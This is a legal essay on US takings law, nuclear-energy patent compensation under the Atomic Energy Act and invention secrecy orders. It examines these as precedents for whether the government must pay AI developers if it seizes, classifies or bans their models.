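# Nuclear and invention-secrecy law as precedents for compensating AI developers

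## When the US government must pay for property it takes or restricts

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays the owner just compensation. The clause bears on whether the federal government must pay a developer if it seizes, classifies or bans an AI model, a question that has begun to come up in AI policy. Congress has twice restricted a dangerous technology and offered money to some of the people who lost by it, so the two statutes, one on nuclear energy and one on invention secrecy, are natural precedents to examine.

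The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of nuclear materials and the plants that made them. It also restricted information about nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and provided payment for some owners and inventors. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The inventor can then ask for compensation.

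These statutes involve four kinds of government action, which the law treats differently. The government can acquire title, as when it collects a company's enriched uranium and becomes the owner. It can use an invention by building or running it without buying the rights, as when the Army makes guns to a steelmaker's patented design. It can impose secrecy, which leaves the owner in possession but forbids disclosure, so the inventor of a cipher machine keeps the drawings but cannot show them to a buyer. It can also forbid an activity, as when a state closes its breweries. A government could take any of these actions with model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work.

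### How courts decide whether there is a taking

The Constitution protects property but does not create it, so a claimant must first point to some other law, often state law, that recognises the interest as property. Land and goods easily qualify, but government permissions often do not. *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which tries money claims against the federal government, describes a company that lost its permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. The company owned the rifles, but the permits were not its property, so it had no claim. According to the Fed Circuit Blog's summary of *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, declined to decide whether a federal licence to use radio spectrum is property and sent the issue back.

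If the government appropriates property itself, deciding whether it must pay takes little further analysis. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal order required raisin growers to hand over a percentage of their crop free of charge. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the property was raisins and not land. A formal demand backed by fines was enough, without the government physically removing the raisins.

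A regulation that leaves the owner in possession can also be a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a state ban on coastal building left the owner of two beachfront lots with land the courts treated as worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when a rule ends all economic use of land, unless the owner's title already contained the limit. Few owners can meet this test. The Court later explained that a 95 per cent loss of value does not qualify. Judges disagree on whether the rule covers anything other than land.

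Courts judge most other restrictions under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the terminal's owner sought payment and lost. Courts weigh three factors: the owner's economic loss, how far the regulation upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The third factor favours the owner when the action resembles an ordinary condemnation of land, but Musser calls this factor's meaning "often mysterious" in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). Courts have no formula for combining the three factors, and results are hard to predict.

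An owner who proves a taking normally receives the property's market value. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a dispute about a tax sale, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that market value is the default when the government condemns property, but not the only measure. Courts have used other measures where market value was too hard to find or would have been plainly unjust to the owner or the public. Payment covers the property but not a business run on it. When the government took the Mitchell family's land for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army test site, it owed them for the land but not for their corn-growing and canning business, which was destroyed by losing the land.

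### Why bans on dangerous uses often go unpaid

Owners who sue over bans have usually lost, even though a ban can destroy most of a property's value. The classic case is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a brewer challenged a state law against making and selling alcohol. The Supreme Court held that a valid law prohibiting a use of property as harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking. The brewer still owned his brewery and could put it to other uses. Such laws rest on what lawyers call the police power, a government's general power to protect the public.

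In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court extended much the same treatment to an activity that was not harmful in itself. In 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to war production. The owners sued for the loss of their right to mine and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reversed because the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines, and the Court was reluctant to find a taking in wartime regulation. The government did take possession of coal mines during the same war because of actual or threatened strikes, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court found a taking.

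The government had to pay the owner of a coal mine that kept producing under its control, but not the owner of a gold mine it ordered to close, even though the closure may have cost the gold mine's owner more. The outcomes depended on what the government acquired rather than on what the owner lost. The Supreme Court has not been consistent about this, since it has also written that a taking depends on the owner's deprivation rather than the government's gain. Still, the two cases are a fair guide to practice. Officials who want an activity to stop are much less likely to owe money if they order it to stop than if they take it over.

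The suits over bump stocks test whether the government must pay owners when it orders them to destroy their property. Bump stocks are attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in 2017, the federal firearms bureau issued a rule classifying them as machine guns, which federal law already prohibited. Owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender their devices. Several complied and then sued for just compensation. The Claims Court dismissed the leading suit in 2019 on police-power grounds.

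In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld that result for a different reason. Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, before these devices existed, according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw. The majority reasoned that a buyer therefore never acquired a right to keep something that the bureau could validly classify as a machine gun. Judge Wallach agreed only with the outcome. In a separate opinion, reprinted by the Fed Circuit Blog (2021), he preferred to rely on the police power.

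The Supreme Court then struck down the rule in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), holding that bump stocks are not machine guns. This removed the valid prohibition on which *McCutchen* depended. The Court of Federal Claims reopened the case, and in May 2025 it held that an order to destroy or surrender property under threat of prosecution could be a physical taking of the kind found in *Horne*. In June 2026 it applied the same reasoning to Slide Fire Solutions, the inventor's company. Slide Fire alleges that it had to destroy more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in all. The court also let the company seek the cost of destroying them. So far the owners have won only the right to continue their suits. In August 2026 the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US* (2026) as premature because claims were still pending.

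An unlawful ban could cost the government more than a lawful one. The Claims Court relied on *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), in which landlords sought payment for a federal halt on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Federal Circuit held that an agency can cause a taking even when it exceeds its authority, if it acts in good faith within its normal duties and Congress has not ruled out liability. The dissenting judge objected that only Congress can commit public money, and estimated that the government could owe more than $50 billion. The government let its deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass in November 2025. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) is an account of the case written for the landlords' trade association, which had backed the suit.

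The bump-stock cases thus support bans without compensation less strongly than they did in 2021. *McCutchen* still helps the government where a valid prohibition predates the property. But to defend a new ban on things people already lawfully own, the government would have to rely on *Mugler* and the police power, a ground the *McCutchen* majority chose not to rely on.

### Trade secrets and patents

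A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The leading case on whether the government can take one is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978, Congress amended the pesticide statute to let the agency disclose much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

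The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause if state law treats them as property. They can pass by sale, by trust or in bankruptcy like other assets, and their value lies in keeping others out, so disclosure destroys the owner's interest even if the information remains useful to the owner. Whether the agency had taken that property depended on the date of each submission:

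| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific about secrecy | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | Possible taking |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure and later use by the agency permitted | No taking |

The statutory promise in the middle period gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation, which the Court considered strong enough to decide the matter without weighing the other factors. After 1978, the company knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. The Court later limited this reasoning in *Horne*, where it refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which growers could be made to give up their right to payment. Musser reports that scholars disagree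 about how much a government can gain merely by declining to promise secrecy.

Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto had to go through binding arbitration with the competitor who benefited before it could sue the government for money. Monsanto would have no claim left against the government if arbitration produced the full loss in market value, but it could sue for any shortfall under the Tucker Act, which lets the Claims Court hear such suits. Musser's statement that the Court "blessed" this system is a little strong, because the Supreme Court required Monsanto to use the procedure first but found it too early to rule on whether the procedure was constitutional.

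By Musser's count, courts have only once struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without payment. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority considered disclosure a total loss of the property, as in *Lucas*, while the other confined *Lucas* to land and found a taking under *Penn Central*.

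The law is less settled for patents, even though the government itself grants them. The Federal Circuit held in 2006 that owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In March 2026 it again agreed that the Claims Court lacked jurisdiction over a takings claim based on infringement (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The Supreme Court added to the doubt in 2018 by describing patents as public franchises that the executive branch may sometimes cancel, although it warned against reading the decision as denying that patents are property under the Takings Clause.

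In its June 2026 bump-stock ruling, the Court of Federal Claims sided firmly with the owners. Slide Fire had ten patents, and the court held that patents are constitutional property and that a ban on the patented product could take them. Nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions support the first holding. The second looks more vulnerable, because a patent gives its owner a right to stop others from making the invention, and Slide Fire never lost that right. The judge reasoned that a right to exclude others must include a right not to be excluded oneself, which would turn a patent into something close to a licence to manufacture. The outcome of an appeal could well depend on that reasoning.

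### Payments that Congress chooses to make

An owner with a constitutional right to just compensation keeps that right whatever a statute says about payment. Congress may also provide for payment to people who have no such right, and it can then decide who qualifies, how much they receive and what they must do to claim it. In *Monsanto*, for example, the Court found no taking of pesticide data submitted after September 1978, but the pesticide statute still entitled the original company to an offer of compensation from any competitor that relied on its data. This entitlement lasted up to 15 years and covered most kinds of data. The original company forfeited the money if it refused to negotiate or arbitrate.

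The fact that a statute provides compensation is poor evidence that the Constitution required it, because Congress may have feared a lawsuit, wanted companies to keep doing research, or thought it fair to share the cost. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided just compensation for some owners, but it also let the Atomic Energy Commission grant or refuse awards to certain inventors who had no right to just compensation. Fear of liability can also lead Congress to restrict less. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those already in lawful private hands, and the Court of Federal Claims concluded that it did so partly to avoid having to pay a large amount in compensation. The evidence cited for that motive is thin, consisting mostly of general complaints about firearms enforcement and uncompensated confiscation.

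## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took and what it paid for

The Atomic Energy Act became law on August 1, 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress wanted to keep the means of making atomic bombs under government control while encouraging research into peaceful uses. The government already owned most of the relevant property, because the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, had paid for the plants and materials. Congress directed the President to transfer these to the new Atomic Energy Commission. The Act's payment provisions covered the smaller amount of privately owned property and varied by type of asset.

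### Materials, plants and ores

Congress went furthest with fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the Commission found able to release large amounts of energy by chain reaction. Section 5 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the owner of all such material in the United States, including any produced later. The Commission could let a private holder keep possession but not title. Three groups had a right to just compensation: people who owned fissionable material when the Act passed, people who owned a substance the Commission later classified as fissionable, and people who lawfully produced fissionable material in privately funded research. They did not have to prove a taking in court, because the Act itself provided for payment.

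The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants for producing fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could requisition or condemn a private plant and the land beneath it, but had to pay the owner just compensation.

Uranium and thorium ore stayed in private ownership, though a mining company needed a licence to sell or export mined ore. The Commission could offer guaranteed prices to obtain supplies. It had to pay just compensation if it requisitioned ore or condemned land containing ore.

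Congress was less generous with ore on public land. It reserved the uranium and thorium there for the United States, subject to existing private claims. If a miner later dug up this ore, the Commission could demand it and would pay a fair sum for finding, mining and processing it, including a profit. The payment could not cover the mineral's value in the ground. A miner could therefore receive considerably less for this ore than an owner would for identical ore, because the miner was in effect selling labour rather than property.

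### Patents before and after August 1946

Section 11 of the Act treated inventors differently depending on whether they already held a patent. It revoked every existing patent on an invention useful only for producing fissionable material or for making atomic weapons. If the invention also had other uses, the owner lost only the patent rights covering fissionable material production, atomic weapons, and nuclear research. The owner of a patent on a pump, for instance, could still enforce it against an oil refinery but not against a uranium plant. The Act gave owners just compensation for the rights it revoked.

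Later inventors never received the rights. The Patent Office could no longer grant a patent on an invention useful solely for production or weapons, and any other new patent gave its owner no rights over those uses or over nuclear research. Congress promised these inventors no just compensation. The majority in *McCutchen*, the bump-stock case, similarly reasoned that people cannot lose a right they never acquired. Inventors still had to describe a relevant invention to the Commission or in a patent application, normally within 60 days of completing it. They could then ask for an award, which the Commission could refuse.

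The Act also provided royalties for patents on civilian uses of atomic energy. The Commission could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest", which allowed the Commission and its licensees to use the invention without the owner's consent. The owner could collect a reasonable royalty but could not get a court order to stop the use.

| Payment | Who could claim it | Where a claimant could challenge the Commission's decision |
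|---|---|---|
| Just compensation | Owners whose patents the Act revoked or the Commission took | Court of Claims or a federal district court |
| Award | Inventors with no right to just compensation who had disclosed their invention | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia |
| Reasonable royalty | Owners whose patents the Commission opened to civilian licensees | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia |

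William and Nellie Fletcher applied for all three kinds of payment in 1948. They held patents on communication circuits and decorative lighting, and alleged that the government was using their inventions at about 136 institutions. In *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge Miller (1951) explained that just compensation and an award were alternatives. A claimant could receive an award only if they had made an invention useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, had no patent on it that would support a claim for just compensation, and had disclosed it completely. The Commission also had to have used the invention.

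The Fletchers lost because the Commission found that their inventions had no such use and denied using them. The requirement of actual use is the weakest part of the ruling. Miller considered it implicit in the Act, but the text mentions actual use only as a factor in deciding how much to pay. Under this requirement, an inventor got nothing if the Act ruled out a patent and the Commission then chose another design.

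### From application to payment

Claimants applied first to the Patent Compensation Board, which consisted of two or more Commission employees. In valuing a claim, the Board had to consider any defence that an accused infringer could raise, how far federally financed research had produced the invention, how useful, novel and important the invention was, and how much the government had used it. The Board could also consider the owner's costs. The same factors applied to just compensation and to awards, and they did not include market value, the usual constitutional measure.

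Under section 13, an owner who rejected the Commission's figure for just compensation received half of it and could sue for more, at the risk of ending up with less. Suppose the Commission valued a patent at $100,000. The owner could take $50,000 to live on during the suit. If the court set just compensation at $160,000, the owner would collect another $110,000. If the court set it at $80,000, the owner would collect only another $30,000, and the total would be $20,000 less than the Commission's figure.

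Inventors seeking awards had weaker judicial review. They had 30 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia, which had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The court could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not set a higher award itself.

### Hobbs and the Oak Ridge valves

James C. Hobbs, a mechanical engineer, tested these provisions for about fifteen years. In 1943 the Kellex Corporation was building a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate fissionable uranium from a corrosive uranium gas. The pipes needed valves so tight that leaks would take more than eighty years to raise the pressure inside by one atmosphere, and no existing valve met that standard. Kellex hired Hobbs as a part-time consultant. He refused to sign away his patent rights, both when he joined and afterward. He designed a gate valve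 and a smaller instrument valve that worked, and the plant installed more than 5,000 of the gate valves and 51,000 of the instrument valves.

Hobbs applied for patents in 1945 and 1946 and received them in 1950 and 1952. In 1956 he asked the Board for just compensation. The Board refused, reasoning that the government had a "shop right", the free licence an employer gets when an employee develops an invention with the employer's time and tools. The Board thought the Act had taken nothing from Hobbs because the government could already use the valves for free.

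Judge Wisdom (1967), in *James C. Hobbs v. United States of America, Atomic Energy Commission*, rejected this reasoning. The Act had ended Hobbs's rights against everybody, including private companies that might have bought a licence, so he had lost something even if the government owed no royalty for its own use. The Board could use the pricing factors to reduce his payment, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. It could refuse payment only if it found that he had never had any rights, for example because his invention was not patentable. Wisdom also found that the government had no shop right, because Hobbs had worked for a contractor and had made his position clear throughout.

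The ruling also weakened the distinction between earlier and later inventors. Hobbs had only pending applications when the Act passed, so on a strict reading he held no patent for Congress to revoke. The court treated a pending application as an incomplete right that becomes property when the patent issues, and it allowed him to claim just compensation.

The Board held more hearings and refused payment again in 1970. In Wisdom's second *Hobbs* opinion (1971), the court reached different results for the two valves. An inventor could not patent something that had been on sale for more than a year before the application. Hobbs applied for the gate-valve patent on February 15, 1945. The Crane Company, which had a contract to supply the plant's valves, issued production orders for the gate valve on February 4, 1944, eleven days before the cutoff. The court held that the valve was on sale by then,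 even though the sale was secret and Hobbs was not the seller, so the patent was invalid and he was owed nothing for it.

Hobbs argued that he should receive something for the gate valve even without a valid patent, because the Act had required him to disclose it. The court disagreed, following an earlier ruling that awards were only for inventions that had never been patented. So an inventor with an invalid patent could end up worse off than one who had never obtained a patent.

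Hobbs won on the instrument valve. The court upheld that patent, found that the government's valves infringed it, and ruled that federally financed research had played no part in the invention. But this was much the smaller claim. According to the opinion, the government had bought about $25 million worth of gate valves and only about $800,000 worth of instrument valves. Government lawyers wanted to base the payment on a licence in which Hobbs had charged Crane 5 per cent of sales, which would have come to about $40,000. The court rejected the comparison because the licence covered other valves and may have included other payments.

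In its 1971 opinion, the court sent the case back to the Board to work out a sum, adding that it hoped not to see a third appeal. The parties later settled.

### The unpaid right to produce

Section 4, the Act's broadest restriction, had no payment clause. It made it a crime to own a production plant or produce fissionable material without authority, punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 13 provided just compensation only for property taken under sections 5 and 11. Under the Act, a company that owned a plant could therefore claim the plant's value, but not the years of profit it had expected from running it.

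Philips, the Dutch electronics company, tried to recover for this kind of loss through its patent rights. It held a non-exclusive licence to use a patent of the physicist Enrico Fermi in the United States, and it argued that Congress had taken the licence by forbidding private companies to do what the licence allowed. Judge Wright (1963), in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, agreed that the Act had stopped Philips from using the process. But a patent gives its owner a right to exclude others, and a non-exclusive licence protects the holder from a suit by that owner. Neither creates a right to produce fissionable material, so revoking the patent could not have taken one. The Board could pay only for losses listed in the Act, which did not include this one.

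Wright was interpreting the statute and did not decide whether the Fifth Amendment required payment for the lost right to produce. A company could have raised that question in a separate suit, but it would probably have lost, because the Supreme Court had denied compensation to the brewery in *Mugler* and the gold mines in *Central Eureka*. Wright's distinction between excluding others and producing for oneself is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 *Slide Fire* ruling, which treated a ban on a patented product as a possible taking of the patent.

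### What claimants received

According to Wright, the Commission took almost two years to issue rules for compensation claims and almost three to name the Board's members. The Board later dismissed all of Philips's claims as too late, although the Act contained no deadline, and the court reversed that decision. Philips had also never filed the required report for processes it had shared with the Manhattan Project, but the court let it seek an award for them because the government was assumed to know about them already. Congress added a six-year deadline in 1961.

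The best summary of the Board's work is *Incentives & Awards* (1976), an appendix to a patent-policy report by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the Board from the Commission. In thirty years the Board had docketed 38 cases and decided 29. Claimants appealed seven, and the courts upheld the Board's decision in four. The other three, including *Hobbs* and *Philips*, went back to the Board and ended in negotiated settlements, the largest of which was Hobbs's.

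The median case took three years and four months. Six took more than five years, and one was pending for 18 years. ERDA blamed the longest delays on appeals, drawn-out negotiations, and the illness or death of Board members. ERDA thought the Board compared well with federal courts hearing patent cases, though it was judging its own agency's work.

The government settled four of the most important claims without a Board decision, for less than $1 million in total. The claims came from Fermi's group, the French atomic energy commission, the discoverers of basic plutonium chemistry, and the owners of patents on separating uranium as a gas. ERDA wrote that these inventions were relevant to billions of dollars in purchases of reactors and enriched uranium.

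Fermi's group received $300,000 of that. Their patent, granted in 1940, covered a method they had discovered in Rome for making radioactive substances with slowed neutrons. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reports that the money covered both the partial revocation of the patent and the government's earlier infringement. It lists eight equal interests in the patent, which makes each worth $37,500 before expenses. One holder, Bruno Pontecorvo, had disappeared in 1950 after flying to Finland. He had already assigned half his interest, and the Treasury was to hold the remaining $18,750. *Slow Neutrons*, a history of the patent, describes its acquisition as "slow and bargained".

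It is hard to judge whether these sums were fair, because there was no private market for a process that only the government could lawfully use. The law that eliminated the market also left inventors with little bargaining power. At a 1964 congressional hearing, excerpted by ERDA in the same volume as *Incentives & Awards*, Representative Hosmer accused the Board of delaying until inventors accepted "unreasonably meager figures". The Commission's lawyer, Roland Anderson, denied this, saying that applicants often caused the delays themselves and that many asked for a percentage of "a fabulous figure". Commissioner Ramey recalled at the same hearing that Fermi had suggested a penny a neutron when asked what royalty his reactor patent deserved.

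The settlements are consistent with either account. Patents contribute only part of a reactor's value, and some of the claims may have been weak. But a payment of less than 0.1 per cent of the related purchases is small enough to make Hosmer's complaint plausible.

### How Congress loosened the regime

By 1954 Congress was less worried that private companies would build atomic weapons, and President Eisenhower had asked it to let companies develop nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them to own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fissionable material, which the Act called special nuclear material, until Congress authorised private ownership in 1964.

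Congress also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. It dropped the rule that took away patent owners' rights over nuclear research, and it allowed late applications from inventors whom the 1946 Act had shut out. The government kept a temporary power to make owners license important civilian patents. Congress repeatedly extended this power, but the Commission had not used it by 1964.

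Claimants gained in some respects, but patent owners who disputed their just compensation could no longer bring a separate suit in the Court of Claims. Congress sent these cases, along with disputes over awards, to the federal appeals courts. The Board remained, with much the same powers. The current statute, *42 USC 2187*, still allows awards to inventors who have no right to compensation or a royalty. It also allows awards for especially meritorious contributions to atomic energy, a power the Commission used in 1954 to create the Enrico Fermi Award. The Board's current regulations (eCFR, 1981) also cover claims under the Invention Secrecy Act.

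## Payment when the law imposes secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information as well as materials and patents. Section 10 created the category "Restricted Data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Information left the category only when the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national defence and security.

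Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment anyone creates it. A physicist working at home from public textbooks could produce Restricted Data without any official knowing. Ordinary classification applies only after an official decides that particular information is secret, and only if the government owns or controls that information.

Section 10 had no general payment clause. A researcher who made a useful invention could ask for an award, but one who produced a calculation or a design study had no claim under the Act. Congress added a narrow exception in section 173 of the 1954 Act. If the Commission gives another nation Restricted Data based on a privately owned patent application, the United States owes its owner just compensation, and the Commission sets the amount. The owner gets nothing under section 173 if the government keeps the information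 to itself, however long the secrecy lasts.

The best-known test of born secrecy was a free-speech case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress can make privately created information secret from birth, and the case did not raise the question of whether doing so can be a taking.

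The Energy Department, which now holds the Commission's classification powers, has applied the category to private research. In 2001 it classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. No payment for the classification is publicly known. Secrecy limited the company to approved partners but did not prevent it from licensing the process to General Electric in 2006.

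### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies only to people who seek a patent, so an inventor who keeps a discovery as a trade secret cannot receive a secrecy order or claim payment under the Act. Congress passed similar laws for the two world wars. The 1951 Act, which took effect in February 1952, extended the power to impose secrecy orders into peacetime.

The Patent Office screens each application for sensitive subjects and sends those it flags to defence agencies. A screening list from 1971 included gyroscopes, batteries, efficient solar cells and titanium alloys (Maune, *Patent Secrecy Orders*, 2012), so a secrecy order could surprise an inventor with no military customers. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order (Patent Office, Federal Register, 2025). The inventor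 can petition the Commissioner to lift it and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The office continues to examine the application and tells the inventor whether the invention qualifies for a patent, but it withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. During a declared national emergency, it stays in force without renewal. President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept orders in force until the late 1970s. A few orders have lasted more than forty years.

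Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner may treat an invention under a secrecy order as abandoned if its owner publishes it or files for a foreign patent without consent. The owner then loses the patent and forfeits every claim against the United States based on the invention, including any claim for compensation. A wilful violation of the order is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

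The Patent Office reported 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. That year it imposed 356 new orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent lawyer, gives a more recent total of 6,543.

These orders mainly cover work done with government support, where the inventor often has a contract and an obvious customer. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and none in fiscal 2024. Orders also differ in severity. Of the 350 that defence agencies requested in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type, which rests on export controls and allows patent filings in certain foreign countries.

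### What section 183 pays for

The wartime laws had offered payment only for the government's use of an invention, and the inventor could not sue until the patent issued. The Defense Department's draft of the 1951 bill widened payment to cover damage caused by secrecy itself. Section 183 of the patent code therefore lets the applicant claim compensation for harm from the secrecy order and for government use that results from the applicant's disclosure. An inventor whose device the government never builds can still claim for harm from the order. Under the 1946 Act, as the court read it in *Fletcher*, an inventor in the same position could not receive an award.

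The right to claim begins when the Patent Office tells the applicant that the invention would qualify for a patent if not for the secrecy order. It ends six years after the patent issues. People who made the invention while working full-time for the government cannot sue. An inventor whose invention is useful only in atomic weapons probably cannot claim either, because the law forbids patents on such inventions, so the application would never qualify.

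A claimant can apply to the agency that requested the order, which can agree to a full settlement. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the claimant can sue for the rest. Suppose the agency values the loss at $1 million and pays $750,000. If a court later sets just compensation at $1.4 million, the claimant receives another $650,000. The claimant can instead wait for the patent and go straight to the Court of Federal Claims, but if the order never ended, no patent would issue and this option would be unavailable.

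The agency can settle a claim in full, and if it pays only 75 per cent, the court can award the balance. Maune therefore overstates the problem by writing that the statute "requires" the agency to pay only 75 per cent, and by repeating an argument that this amounts to taking the other quarter. The claimant's position is weaker because the statute permits a partial payment but does not require one, so the agency can pay nothing and leave the inventor to finance a lawsuit.

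### Suing over an invention that is still secret

In 1941, the physicist Otto Halpern devised a way for objects to escape detection by radar. He developed it at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a contract that left him the rights to the original discovery. The government imposed a secrecy order in May 1945 and was still renewing it eleven years later, when he sued. Government lawyers argued that he could not sue until the order ended. They added that a public trial would reveal the secret and that no law permitted a closed one.

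Judge Waterman rejected these arguments in the Second Circuit's *Halpern v. United States* (1958). The Act let an inventor apply to the agency while the order was in force, and the sentences that followed allowed a suit without mentioning any further wait. The trial judge could hold a closed trial if it posed no serious risk to military secrets. Waterman thought the practical difficulties were manageable and suggested that the Navy stenographers already typing letters about the invention could record the testimony.

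The government had also invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Waterman held that the Act waived the privilege where a closed trial would be safe. Every suit over a secret invention involves secret evidence, so without a waiver the rights Congress had created would be "completely illusory".

Later courts read the ruling less generously. Eugene Clift had applied for a patent on a cipher device in 1968 and was under a secrecy order for seven months. He sued in 1976, alleging that the government had copied the device, which it denied. To prove his case, he asked for documents on the design of government cipher machines. The trial judge dismissed the suit. An appeals court revived it in 1979, hoping that some documents might become safe to release, but the case then stalled for more than eleven years.

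In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney formally claimed the privilege in *Clift v. United States*, and Judge Burns of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ended the case the following year. Halpern had mostly needed to present information he already had, whereas Clift wanted to examine the government's whole range of cipher technology and no longer held a security clearance. Burns thought the privilege might be waived under *Halpern* where the government admitted using an invention and disputed only the extent of use, but she would not extend *Halpern* to a case where the government denied any use. The Claims Court had reached a similar result in 1983, when it refused to let AT&T obtain evidence about government cipher devices.

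Burns called the outcome "draconian" and wrote that if the privilege blocked most claims, Congress and the President would have to repair the Act. Her reasoning gives the government a strong defence against claims for secret use, because it can deny the use and then withhold the documents needed to test the denial. The privilege is less of an obstacle to claims for damage from the order itself, since the inventor holds most of the evidence of lost customers and abandoned contracts. Clift had dropped his claim for that damage. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes how the privilege also defeated a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software.

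### Proving a loss

James Constant's application concerned a system for automatically identifying vehicles. The government kept it secret from May 1970 to August 1971 and lifted the order while the Patent Office was still examining the application. The order had not delayed a finished patent, but Constant argued that it had made him lose the critical months when rivals were entering the market. The courts allowed his claim to proceed and then required him to prove "actual damages", a phrase that does not appear in the Act.

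He could not supply them. Judge Seto found in 1982 that no American market for such systems had developed, and that Constant had neither built nor tested his own before the order ended. Constant had sent proposals to several companies without winning a contract. The judge also refused to reimburse his legal costs for getting the order lifted. The result seems right on these facts, since a product with no buyers would have earned nothing without the order either. It is more troubling as a general rule, because an inventor under secrecy cannot show the invention to customers or investors, and so cannot create the evidence that courts require. According to Maune, courts later used the *Constant* standard to dismiss claims over sensors built into aircraft wings and a quiet thruster for ships.

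Farrand Optical had a much better claim because the government had used its invention. The company had developed a sight for aiming guns and bombs, and shared its engineering information with a second manufacturer at the government's request. The sight had no commercial use outside weapons, according to *Farrand Optical Co. v. United States* on vLex, so the company lost no civilian customers to secrecy. In 1954 the Defense Department offered $30,000 in full settlement. The company refused, sued, and won a trial judgment of more than $650,000, as Dignan reports in *Patents*.

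The two sides then disputed which court should have heard the case. In *Farrand Optical Co., Inc. v. the United States of America* (1962), a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit threw out the judgment. It concluded that the Act covered only unauthorised government use and that Farrand's claim belonged in the Court of Claims. In 1963, eight years into the litigation, the full court split equally, which left the trial court's jurisdiction intact, according to a later opinion on Leagle.

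A claimant who can prove government use must also show that the use resulted from the disclosure in the application. Honeywell faced this requirement over night-vision goggles that work with colour displays. One of its inventors had applied for a patent in 1985, and the government withheld it for 14 years. The Court of Federal Claims first held that the company had no standing to sue (Courthouse News, *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government*). The appeals court reversed and told the lower court to examine the link between the application and the government's use (Finnegan, *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act*, 2010). If a contractor had designed the same goggles independently, Honeywell would receive nothing under section 183 for the government's use of them.

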